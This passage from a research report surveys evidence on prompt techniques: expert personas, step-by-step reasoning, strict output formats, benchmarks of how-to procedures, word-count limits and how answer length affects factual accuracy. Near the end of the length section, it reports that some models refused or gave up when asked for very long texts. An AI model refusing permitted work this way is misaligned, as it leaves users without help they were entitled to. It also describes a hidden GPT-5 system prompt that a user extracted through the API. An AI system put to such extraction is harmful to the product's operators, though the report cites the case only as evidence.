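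There also appears to be no published controlled comparison of expert personas with no persona on the strongest models of late 2026. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. In the nearest test, by Kassis, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for problems planted in engineering tasks. It found 95% to 97% of them with no persona and 94% to 97% across all the conditions, including a one-line persona and a long, sourced profile of an expert. The model missed so few problems without a persona that the test couldn't have detected much of a benefit. The result does suggest that a strong model already does expert-level work on tasks of this difficulty without being told it is an expert.

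## Asking for numbered steps

The bicycle mechanic prompt also asked for numbered steps. Prompt writers use the word "steps" for at least three different requests:

- "Think step by step before you answer" asks the model to work the problem out before it commits to an answer.
- "Answer in numbered steps" asks for a layout.
- "Answer in exactly five steps" asks for a layout and also fixes how many items it has.

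Only the request to think is meant to make the answer more likely to be correct. Suppose a model without hidden reasoning gets a question *q*. If it writes its working *r* first, the answer *a* is drawn from *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*). If it answers first, the answer is drawn from *P*(*a* | *q*), and any explanation that follows comes too late to improve it.

A numbered layout separates the actions and puts them in order, but it doesn't replace working out the answer. Writing "1. Remove the wheel" doesn't help a model figure out how long the glue needs to dry. Asking for an exact number of steps can also change the content. The short tyre answer contained eight instructions, so a model that must give exactly five steps with one action each has to drop three of them. If it must give twelve, it has to split some instructions or add filler.

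### Telling a model to reason when it already does

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the "think" request to two papers from 2022. One showed that models solve word problems better after seeing worked examples, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The other found that adding "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks without any examples, though a prompt written for the task often improved them more.

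Many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what the instruction to do so still adds, using the roughly 1,300 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the dataset |
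|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Mathstral and Qwen had training that emphasized reasoning, and the instruction added only about 2 points. Llama gained 14 points, probably because it sometimes answers before working through the problem. On a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, it started with a wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16.

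Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with the worked examples than with no prompt. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying the style and format of the examples distracts a model from the problem. Most of the loss disappeared when they used the model's own correct solutions as examples, which supports this explanation.

These are small models without a separate hidden reasoning stage. There is less evidence here on reasoning models. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes research in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' scores on cognitive psychology tasks. It recommends telling the model to "think hard" instead, and gives an anecdote in which ChatGPT-5 miscounted a set of references after thinking for less than 5 seconds but counted them correctly in a new conversation after about 400 seconds.

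*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested the opposite of asking for steps, a prompt that makes a reasoning model skip its reasoning. When the model had many attempts and only one had to be right, it matched or beat its results with full reasoning while using far fewer tokens. This is weak evidence of how well the prompt works for a user who gets only one answer.

There appears to be no published controlled test of "think step by step" on the strongest models of late 2026. The instruction probably helps little when the reasoning setting is on.

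### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

Software often needs answers in a stricter format than a numbered list, such as JSON, which labels each part so that a program can read it. Researchers have debated since 2024 whether strict formats make models reason worse. Asking for numbered steps could cause a milder version of the same problem.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Format restrictions generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter formats tended to lower it more. Strict formats helped on some classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category.

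Their data suggest that some of the losses had mundane causes. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of four names, its JSON answers always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it never reasoned before answering. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.0% when the prompt just asked for JSON to 23.4% when it also specified the fields. About 60% of its JSON answers had parsing errors, so much of the drop may reflect answers that a program couldn't read rather than bad arithmetic.

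In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt blamed the prompts. Kurt works at .txt, which develops tools for structured output and so has an interest in the result. One JSON prompt for the last-letter task told the model that it "must use the tool", but named no tool and didn't mention JSON or which fields to fill in. Kurt wrote a new prompt that named the fields, put the reasoning first and included an example. With it, Llama 3 8B got 73% right when he only asked for JSON and 77% when software also enforced the format. It got 68% with a plain-text format that was also enforced.

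Kurt also rescored one set of plain-text answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded. The answers scored 35% with a strict text-matching rule, 57% with the language model Tam and colleagues had used to read them, and 61% with a more flexible rule. Differences this large between grading methods can easily hide an effect of format.

Part of the dispute comes from treating a request for a format and its enforcement as the same thing. Enforcement, or constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the format:

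$$p_{\text{enforced}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\; p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid in the format}]$$

Here *x*ₜ is the next token, and the last factor is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the rest. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately on maths, science and logic questions. In six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement accounted for only 1.6. Asking for Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots often use for numbered lists, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, depending on the task.

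This partly reconciles the two sides. Kurt's comparison of 73% and 77% tested only enforcement, because both conditions included the request for JSON. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) likewise finds that enforcement helps when the prompt and the expected format match, but that reasoning inside JSON can still do worse than reasoning freely.

Newer commercial models mostly seem to lack this weakness. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when the prompt specified a format.

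In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that such models do well because the tests are too easy for them. Fan's long JSON prompt had fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. As a control, Fan asked for the same things in ordinary prose. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short instruction to think step by step, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts.

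Haiku collapsed largely because it hit the output token limit before finishing. The truncation and the heavier set of fields may explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same model. But GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit, so truncation isn't the only cause. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on harder competition problems, or only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

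Researchers on both sides would probably accept the same remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and then format the result. This brought Haiku back up to 82.0% in Fan's test. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does it within a single response, using 5 to 20 extra tokens. Lee and colleagues found that turning on hidden reasoning also recovered much of the lost accuracy. None of these tests used a plain numbered list for practical advice, but asking a current model for one probably reduces its accuracy little or not at all.

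### Testing whether the steps would work

A maths problem has one right answer to check. A procedure for mending a tyre can go wrong in many places, and there is usually more than one good way to do it. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, built a large test for such procedures:

1. They collected 980,000 tutorial pages from the web, balanced across 14 topics such as food, law and transportation.
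2. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and an ordered list of steps from each suitable page. A program discarded lists with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, or with a lot of repetition.
3. GPT-4.1 then removed procedures that depended on a particular product or a computer interface, and those whose order didn't matter. It rewrote the goals to be more specific, and listed the tools and materials that the steps used.
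4. This left 351,162 procedures. They set aside 500 per topic, or 7,000 in total, as a benchmark.
5. The model under test receives the goal, the materials and the number of steps in the web version. It has to write exactly that many steps, each a single concise sentence with one main action.
6. An LLM judge compares the result with the web version and lists any critical failures.

The judge is supposed to accept valid alternatives. For example, if the goal is a painted flowerpot to give as a gift, a different message on the pot is fine. The fixed number of steps and the short sentences make answers easier to compare and limit how much a model can raise its score by writing more. Models trained on this score without a length limit learned to write longer answers.

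The score is the share of procedures without a critical failure:

$$\text{Score}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[J(g,R,S^{*},\hat S)=\text{no failure}\big]$$

*D* is the set of test items, *g* the goal, *R* the list of materials, *S*\* the web procedure, *Ŝ* the model's procedure and *J* the judge's verdict. A procedure with one critical failure scores zero, the same as one with six. This scoring is much harsher than factual precision, under which the tyre answer with the 5-second glue scored 75%.

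To check GPT-5's judgments, three people labelled 200 procedures. GPT-5 agreed with their majority on 83.0%, while individual annotators agreed with the others on 84.7% to 88.5%. Chang and colleagues then trained a cheaper judge with 8 billion parameters on GPT-5's verdicts, and it agreed with the annotators' majority on 80.5%.

With the cheaper judge, GPT-5 scored 68.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.1%. Stronger models have come out since. The closed models ranked in the same order when other models acted as judge, but the scores depend heavily on the judge. The same answers from Qwen3-8B scored 38.5% with the cheaper judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody carried out the procedures, so GPT-5's 68% is useful for comparing models but isn't the chance that a reader would succeed.

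### Models learn the form early

Chang and colleagues also tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish snapshots from different points in training. The earliest snapshot of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote the wrong number of steps in 9.4% of its answers, and the next one in 2.4%. After that, the rate stayed around 1% to 2%. The share of procedures without a critical failure rose from 4.3% in the first snapshot to 13.3% in the second, and kept rising to 42.5% in the finished model. So almost all of the improvement after the second snapshot was in whether the steps would work.

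Procedures that needed more steps were harder for every model. If *p* is the chance that a procedure has no critical failure, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Each additional step multiplied GPT-5's odds by 0.846, after adjusting for topic, number of materials and relative length. For a procedure that starts at GPT-5's average of 68%, five more steps would give

$$\frac{0.68}{0.32}\times 0.846^{5}\approx 0.92,\qquad p\approx\frac{0.92}{1.92}\approx 48\%$$

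This doesn't mean that asking for more steps makes an answer worse. The required count always matched the web version, so longer lists went with more complicated tasks. Separating the effect of step count from that of task complexity would require requesting different numbers of steps for the same task, which Chang and colleagues didn't do.

Most of the failures they found fall into a few types:

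- **Omitted steps.** Gemini 2.5 Pro explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30-day wait in which the co-owners can buy it.
- **Missing quantities, times or temperatures.** A recipe tells the reader to cook something without saying for how long.
- **Wrong values.** A lentil recipe soaks the lentils for 30 minutes, while the reference soaks them for 8 hours.
- **Contradictions.** Instructions for a wooden toy have the reader cut five equal pieces and then arrange them from largest to smallest.

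Their main cooking example is a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker. In the web version, the reader preheats the cooker on high for 15 to 20 minutes, cooks the nuts covered on high for 15 minutes, and then cooks them uncovered on low for 2 to 3 hours. In the model's version, the reader just cooks them on low heat, stirring occasionally, until the glaze thickens, with no mention of the lid or the cooking time.

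The model wrote the required eight steps, but the nuts are cooling on racks by the end of the fourth. The other four tell the reader to cover the nuts with waxed paper, let the glaze set, make sure the nuts are dry and crisp, and serve them. These last steps look like padding to reach the count, though one example can't establish that. Either way, the list had room for the missing times and settings.

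### Ordering steps and spotting wrong ones

In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of the job are difficult for models. They took 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow and gave models several tasks based on each. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for two commercial models and a small open one.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
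|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the missing step from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find the step that came from another procedure | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Write a whole procedure without critical failures | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.1% isn't comparable with GPT-5's 68.0% on the other benchmark. The wikiHow procedures are short, with a median of four steps, and the models could write any number of steps. The two benchmarks also used different judges, although both applied the same idea of a critical failure.

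The 92.1% may also be inflated. On 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, the models' average rate of valid procedures was 16.2 points lower. Some models may have memorized the older articles, but the newer set is small and has shorter goal descriptions, which could also explain the drop.

Putting steps in order gets harder as lists get longer. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. These figures understate its ability because the scoring requires an exact match, even when some steps can be swapped harmlessly. Human annotators also judged only 81.5% of a sample of 200 reference lists to be correct. Still, models that ordered steps well also tended to write valid procedures, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 14 model configurations.

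Hidden reasoning made less difference than the maths results might suggest. Turning it on in Qwen3-32B raised ordering accuracy by 1.0 point and the rate of valid procedures by 1.9 points. Cohere's Command A Reasoning wrote valid procedures 14.6 points more often than the ordinary Command A, but the two variants were trained separately, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

### What numbering does for a reader and a grader

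Numbered steps make it easier for readers to find their place again in the middle of a task, and they make the intended order explicit. These are good reasons to ask for them, although neither benchmark tested these benefits by having people follow the instructions.

Numbered steps are easy to count automatically, and a grader can link each fault to a particular step. But people don't agree very well on where the faults are. Chang and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.593 on whether a procedure had any critical failure, but only 0.307 on where the first one occurred, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

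Numbering can also make a bad procedure look finished. In early trials, annotators were paid to look for failures and had a reference procedure from the web, which ordinary readers usually don't have. Many still either treated every difference from the reference as a critical failure or missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Agreement was only 0.273 until Chang and colleagues improved the training and selected the best annotators.

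For the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a correct step count is almost no evidence that a procedure works. The model wrote the wrong number of steps in 0.03% of its answers, but about 70% of its procedures had a critical failure. Even if every procedure with the wrong count was among the failures, more than 99.9% of the failed procedures had the right number of steps.

An evaluator has to check the steps themselves to know whether a prompt for numbered steps improved the answers. Rahmani and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B explained in five steps how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour. The reader measures a cup of flour, sifts it several times and stores it in an airtight container. The steps leave out the cornstarch that replaces two tablespoons of the flour in the reference answer, so the result is still all-purpose flour.

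## Whether models write to the length they are given

The bicycle mechanic prompt also asked for "about 300 words". A simple program can count the words of an answer, so this demand is the easiest of the three to check. It is harder to obey than it looks, because a model writes one token at a time and has no word counter to consult. Prompt writers and developers limit length in five main ways:

- "Write exactly 300 words" sets a target that the answer can miss in either direction.
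- "Write at most 300 words" sets a maximum, which a one-word answer also meets.
- "Write at least 300 words" sets a minimum, which padding can meet.
- "Be thorough" leaves the length to the model.
- A token cut-off stops the text after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. The developer sets it in the software that runs the model. Unless the prompt mentions it, the model has no information about the cut-off and can't plan a shorter answer.

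A model that doesn't plan for a length limit can get many more answers wrong. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting short solutions to school maths problems from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. When they used a cut-off that brought the average solution down to about 200 tokens, and counted every truncated solution as wrong, the model got about 6% of the problems right. When they steered it towards shorter solutions with the same average length, it got about 63% right.

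Vague requests have a different problem, because models differ widely in how much they write by default. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants on questions from everyday life and work, the final answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23,679 characters in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 averaged 12,264, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 7,576. A product team that tells each of these models to "be thorough" should expect answers of very different lengths.

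### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on the three kinds of numerical limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, were 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of long documents. Each task was combined with each kind of limit at ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), which made 10,800 prompts. One prompt is a question about how to use Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, to be answered in at least 1,024 words.

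The score depends on how far the answer misses the limit, relative to the limit. If the prompt asks for *L* words and the model writes *N*, the deviation is *d* = (*N* − *L*)/*L*. The scores for the three limits are

$$S_{\text{equal}}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & d<0\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & d\ge 0\end{cases}\qquad S_{\text{at most}}=\begin{cases}100 & d<0\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & d\ge 0\end{cases}\qquad S_{\text{at least}}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & d<0\\ 100 & d\ge 0\end{cases}$$

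An answer that is 10% too long for an exact target scores 82, and one that is 10% too short scores 61. The shorter answer scores lower because users can delete extra text but have to write missing text themselves. This reasoning makes sense for an essay, but less so for a form field that rejects anything over the limit.

Suppose a prompt asks for 500 words and the model writes 620. The deviation is 120/500 = 0.24, so the exact-target score is 100*e*^(−0.48), or about 62. The table compares this with an answer that is 120 words too short.

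| Limit | Score for 620 words | Score for 380 words |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 words | 61.9 | 30.1 |
| At most 500 words | 61.9 | 100 |
| At least 500 words | 100 | 30.1 |

A strict pass/fail check would fail the 620-word answer on the first two limits, just as it would fail an answer of 501 words. "Be thorough" gives no number to score against, so an evaluator would have to judge the content. A token cut-off after the 500th word would produce a perfect length score, but the reader would lose the last fifth of the answer, which in a repair guide could include the tyre pressure.

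The next table shows some of the LIFEBench results. The first three score columns are averages over all ten lengths, and the rest are for exact targets of particular lengths.

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least | Exactly 16 | Exactly 1,024 | Exactly 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 77.8 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 36.1 |
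| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 80.9 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 3.7 |

The other 21 models all scored below 60 on exact targets. The averages for maximums and minimums are much higher, but they include many limits that almost any answer would meet. A model gets full marks for "at most 8,192 words" by writing one paragraph, and for "at least 16 words" by writing normally. GPT-4o scored 100 on most minimums up to 512 words, but 28.2 at 2,048 words and 1.9 at 8,192.

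Control over length also varies by task, with summaries scoring lowest in 19 of the 26 models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the long source documents were the cause, so they cut texts to different lengths and asked models to continue them. In 21 models, control over length got markedly worse as the given text got longer. A system prompt that sets a length may therefore work less well when the user pastes in a long document.

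### Very short and very long targets

Very short targets are hard partly because of the scoring. An answer of 15 words instead of 16 loses 27 points, while an answer one word short of 1,024 loses about half a point. But some models also overran short targets badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning missed the 16-word target by 91% on average, or about 15 words. A few very long answers must account for much of that average, because the model scored 58.5, and overrunning by 91% every time would have scored only 16.

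Models also give inaccurate counts of the words they have written. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their answers, the models tended to exceed short limits and give counts that were too low, and to fall short of long limits and give counts that were too high. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model, gave counts that matched the requested length even when its answers did not.

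Reasoning models can partly get around this by counting in their hidden reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft there, counted its words, and revised it if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat when the target was 16 words but failed with long targets, where a full draft would run to thousands of words.

When the target is very long, nearly all the errors are answers that stop far too soon. To test whether software limits on answer length were the cause, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for about its official maximum if that was lower. Most of the models that failed stopped well before their own maximum, so the limit wasn't the cause. Some refused, replied that they couldn't write so much, or ended early. These responses became much more common when the target was above 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they made up more than 10% of answers on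 average. A model trained only on raw text also refused at times, so safety training can't be the only cause.

o3-mini's results show that the type of limit can matter as much as the ability to write at length. Asked for at least 8,192 words, it fell short by only 12% on average. Asked for exactly 8,192, it missed by 66%. It could evidently write most of the requested amount, but the demand for an exact number made its answers much worse by this measure.

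Training on long texts helps models meet long targets but makes them less accurate on short ones. On LIFEBench, LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for long writing, scored 26.1 on exact targets of 8,192 words, compared with 3.7 for the original model. On 16-word targets, it scored 21.1 and the original scored 47.0. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that LongWriter kept accurately to story lengths of up to 100,000 tokens, while most other models fell short. That paper's prompts also specified a number of sections, which may have given the model a plan to follow, whereas LIFEBench gave only the total length.

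### Have newer models closed the gap?

Models often miss exact word counts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, on 100 short factual or explanatory requests with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Told to "Answer using exactly N words", the 11 models in the main analysis hit the target 49.5% of the time. (Two Gemini models were left out because of problems with their recorded outputs.) The average error was 0.71 words, which is close enough for most purposes, so a strict pass rate understates how well these models control length.

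Models complied much more often when given a range instead of an exact number. When told to write between 8 and 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time. A prompt writer who doesn't need an exact number should probably give a range.

The wording of the limit made a large difference. Compliance fell to 18.7% with "Use no word count except N". In a comparison of nine models, it was 54.9% with the plain wording but 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which contains no negative. People found the variants unambiguous. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain version. Zhan and colleagues changed several features of the sentence at once, so they can't say which one matters most. On this evidence,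 a short, positive instruction with the number early in the sentence is the safest choice. The study used no system prompt, though, so applying this to a limit placed there is an assumption.

The wording of the instruction also affects which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

For longer targets, the closest thing to a new LIFEBench is a version by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that counts tokens instead of words, with targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. On exact targets, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.5 without reasoning, the same as the much older GPT-4o, and 53.2 with reasoning, the best result of any commercial model tested. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 47.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3. These scores aren't comparable with the original LIFEBench scores, and tokens are an awkward unit for a model because it gets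 no explicit count of them. The results suggest that turning on reasoning helps more than moving to a newer model.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, write military planning briefs based on packets of ten to twelve documents. The prompt set a limit of 3,000 words, and a program cut off anything beyond it. Each model wrote at least three briefs for each of ten scenarios, or at least 600 in total, and fewer than half (285) ended before the limit. The task may have encouraged long briefs, since it required twelve kinds of analysis and the grading rewarded coverage. A 300-word limit on a simple question is probably much easier to keep to.

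No one appears to have published results from the original LIFEBench for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how well they would meet exact targets of several thousand words.

### How a model can keep to a length at all

To write about 300 words, a model has to choose content that fits and stop at the right place. Researchers have found information inside models that could support both, though the evidence that models track their position is stronger than the evidence that they plan ahead.

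In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models plan their answers before writing them. They recorded the internal activity of small open models, such as Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, after each model had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from this activity how many tokens the answer would have. For the chat versions of the models, the probe's predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths, and the correlation remained strong on a different set of prompts. The models' own estimates, when the researchers asked for them, were much worse than the probe's.

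This doesn't prove that the model plans the length. Some questions get longer answers than others, and a probe could predict length well just by detecting the type of question. The prompts also didn't focus on requested lengths, so the result is little evidence of how a model handles "write 300 words". Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the activity they measured influences the answer.

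*Length Value Model* uses similar information to control the length. If an answer will have *L* tokens and the model has written *t* of them, the remaining length becomes a number between −1 and 0:

$$G_t=-(1-\gamma^{\,L-t})$$

Here γ is a constant slightly below 1. The value is close to −1 when a lot of text remains and reaches 0 at the end, so answers of 50 tokens and 30,000 tokens fit on the same scale. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict this value after every token. To hit an exact target, the system compares several likely next tokens and picks the one whose predicted remaining length is closest to the number of tokens still needed. With 20 tokens left, for example, it favours tokens that tend to lead to an ending about 20 tokens later.

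This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on exact token targets from 30.9 to 64.8, well above any of the commercial models without such help. Adding up to eight rounds of revision raised the score to 83.6, with an average miss of 6%. The small model could therefore produce text of nearly the right length, but didn't when it had only the instruction. The extra predictions made generation almost twice as slow, even with a shortcut that skipped most of them. Another approach is to train the model itself to follow length limits. *LARFT* (2026) assembled 8,732 training examples for this, with limits between 10 and 4,000 words.

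The most detailed account of counting inside a model comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width, such as old emails. They gave it prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters without stating the width. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks well. It does this in roughly four steps:

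1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to estimate its position in the line.
2. It estimates the line width from the earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to estimate how many characters remain.
4. It compares that with the length of the word it is likely to write next, and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

If the width is 50 characters and the line already has 42, a nine-character word goes on the next line. The count is approximate. Probes that read the position from the model's early layers were typically off by about five characters.

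Unlike the work on planning, this study tested cause and effect. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal count with the pattern for a different number, the model broke the line in a different place. Deleting the count mainly affected predictions of line breaks and had little effect on predictions of other words. In a follow-up, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar position signals in open models.

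The task in this study is very different from writing a 500-word answer. Each line is at most 150 characters, the count restarts with each line, and the model had seen a huge amount of text with fixed line widths in training. Nobody appears to have shown that models use the same mechanism to count hundreds of words. If they do, an approximate count would fit the results above, in which models came close to short targets but often missed them by a word.

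### Length settings in products

Models also have a default length, which comes partly from training and may come partly from instructions that the model's maker adds. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025), published in August 2025, reproduces a prompt that Tommy Hughes extracted from GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface. The prompt set a "desired oververbosity" of 3 for the final answer, on a scale from 1, the minimum needed to satisfy the request, to 10, a maximally detailed answer with context, explanations and possibly several examples. This setting is only a default, and under the prompt the model should follow any length that the user or developer asks for.

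OpenAI had not published this text. Willison couldn't confirm it, but thought it was probably accurate because a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its setting, the answer was about 3 out of 10. This is weak evidence, because his question used the word "oververbosity" and a model can generate a plausible but made-up answer. His tests do show that GPT-5 received some hidden text, since it gave the current date, which he hadn't supplied.

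When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also gave developers an official verbosity setting, which can be low, medium or high. The leak doesn't show whether this setting works by changing the hidden number. Either way, it is closer to "be brief" or "be thorough" than to a word limit. It shifts the typical length but doesn't guarantee a particular one, so a developer who needs 300 words still has to ask for them and check the word count.

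If the leak is accurate, GPT-5 was instructed to be fairly concise even in tests with "no system prompt", so some of the extra length when it is asked for detail would come from overriding that instruction.

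## How length changes accuracy

When a system prompt makes an answer longer, the answer usually contains more true statements and more false ones. Short length limits can also reduce accuracy by removing intermediate steps or corrections that the answer needed. The net effect depends on the task and on how the evaluator scores the answers.

### The same biographies at five lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of length so far in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people with different professions and degrees of fame. They varied only one line of the system prompt, which set the target length at around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. One language model then split each biography into separate facts, and another compared each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a fact, a third model checked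 it against Google search results.

Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. In both cases, the share of unsupported facts rose by roughly two-thirds between 100 and 500 words.

To see what the extra text is like, assume that GPT-4o states 20 facts per 100 words. (Only the percentages come from the experiment.) The 100-word biography then has 20 facts and about 1 error, and the 500-word biography has 100 facts and about 9.5 errors. The precision of the 80 added facts is

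$$\frac{100\times 0.905-20\times 0.945}{80}=\frac{71.6}{80}=89.5\%$$

This calculation treats the long biography as the short one plus 80 facts, although GPT-4o wrote each biography from scratch. The same calculation with the 200-word result gives an accuracy of 89.9% for the second 20 facts and 89.4% for the remaining 60. So the added facts don't seem to get steadily less accurate. The first 100 words are unusually accurate, and after that about one fact in ten is wrong, at least up to 500 words.

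The checking method agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the whole drop in precision. If it was equally unreliable at every length, the trend is still real. But longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm with a web search, so some of the drop may consist of true facts that the checker couldn't find. Precision probably does fall with length, since earlier studies that Zhao and colleagues cite also found more errors in later text, but the size of the drop is less certain. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a frontier model of late 2026.

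### Why the extra facts are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Errors spread.** One mistake leads to others later in the answer.
- **The context gets long.** The model has more of its own text to take into account, which makes it less accurate.
- **Reliable facts run out.** The model states what it knows best first, and then has to fill the remaining space with things it is less sure of.

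To test whether errors spread, they marked each fact in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated how strongly each mark *x*ₜ correlates with the mark *k* facts later:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N-k}d_t\,d_{t+k}}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}d_t^{\,2}}$$

Here *N* is the number of facts, *d*ₜ is *x*ₜ − *x̄*, and *x̄* is the average mark. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. An error therefore makes the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong but has little effect on later ones.

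They also planted errors in the opening sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Across the biographies, this lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of the second barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.5%. Everything after the opening was 91.2% accurate with the planted error and 90.8% accurate without it.

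A test of the effect of context had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words on a person's early life, then 200 words on their career. Only the career section was scored, and its precision was 92.5% after a short first section and 92.3% after one of around 400 words. When the first section covered personal life instead, the career section's precision rose very slightly as the first section got longer.

One experiment tested whether the model runs out of facts about a topic as an answer gets longer. GPT-4o wrote two 400-word answers covering two topics, such as early life and career. Precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one topic and 88.3% when each answer gave 200 words to each topic. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%.

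All of these answers were 400 words long, so the difference came from how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic at a time, not from total length. The precision was also lower than in the 500-word biographies, which could cover a person's whole life. Asking for 400 words is therefore riskier for a narrow subject than for a broad one.

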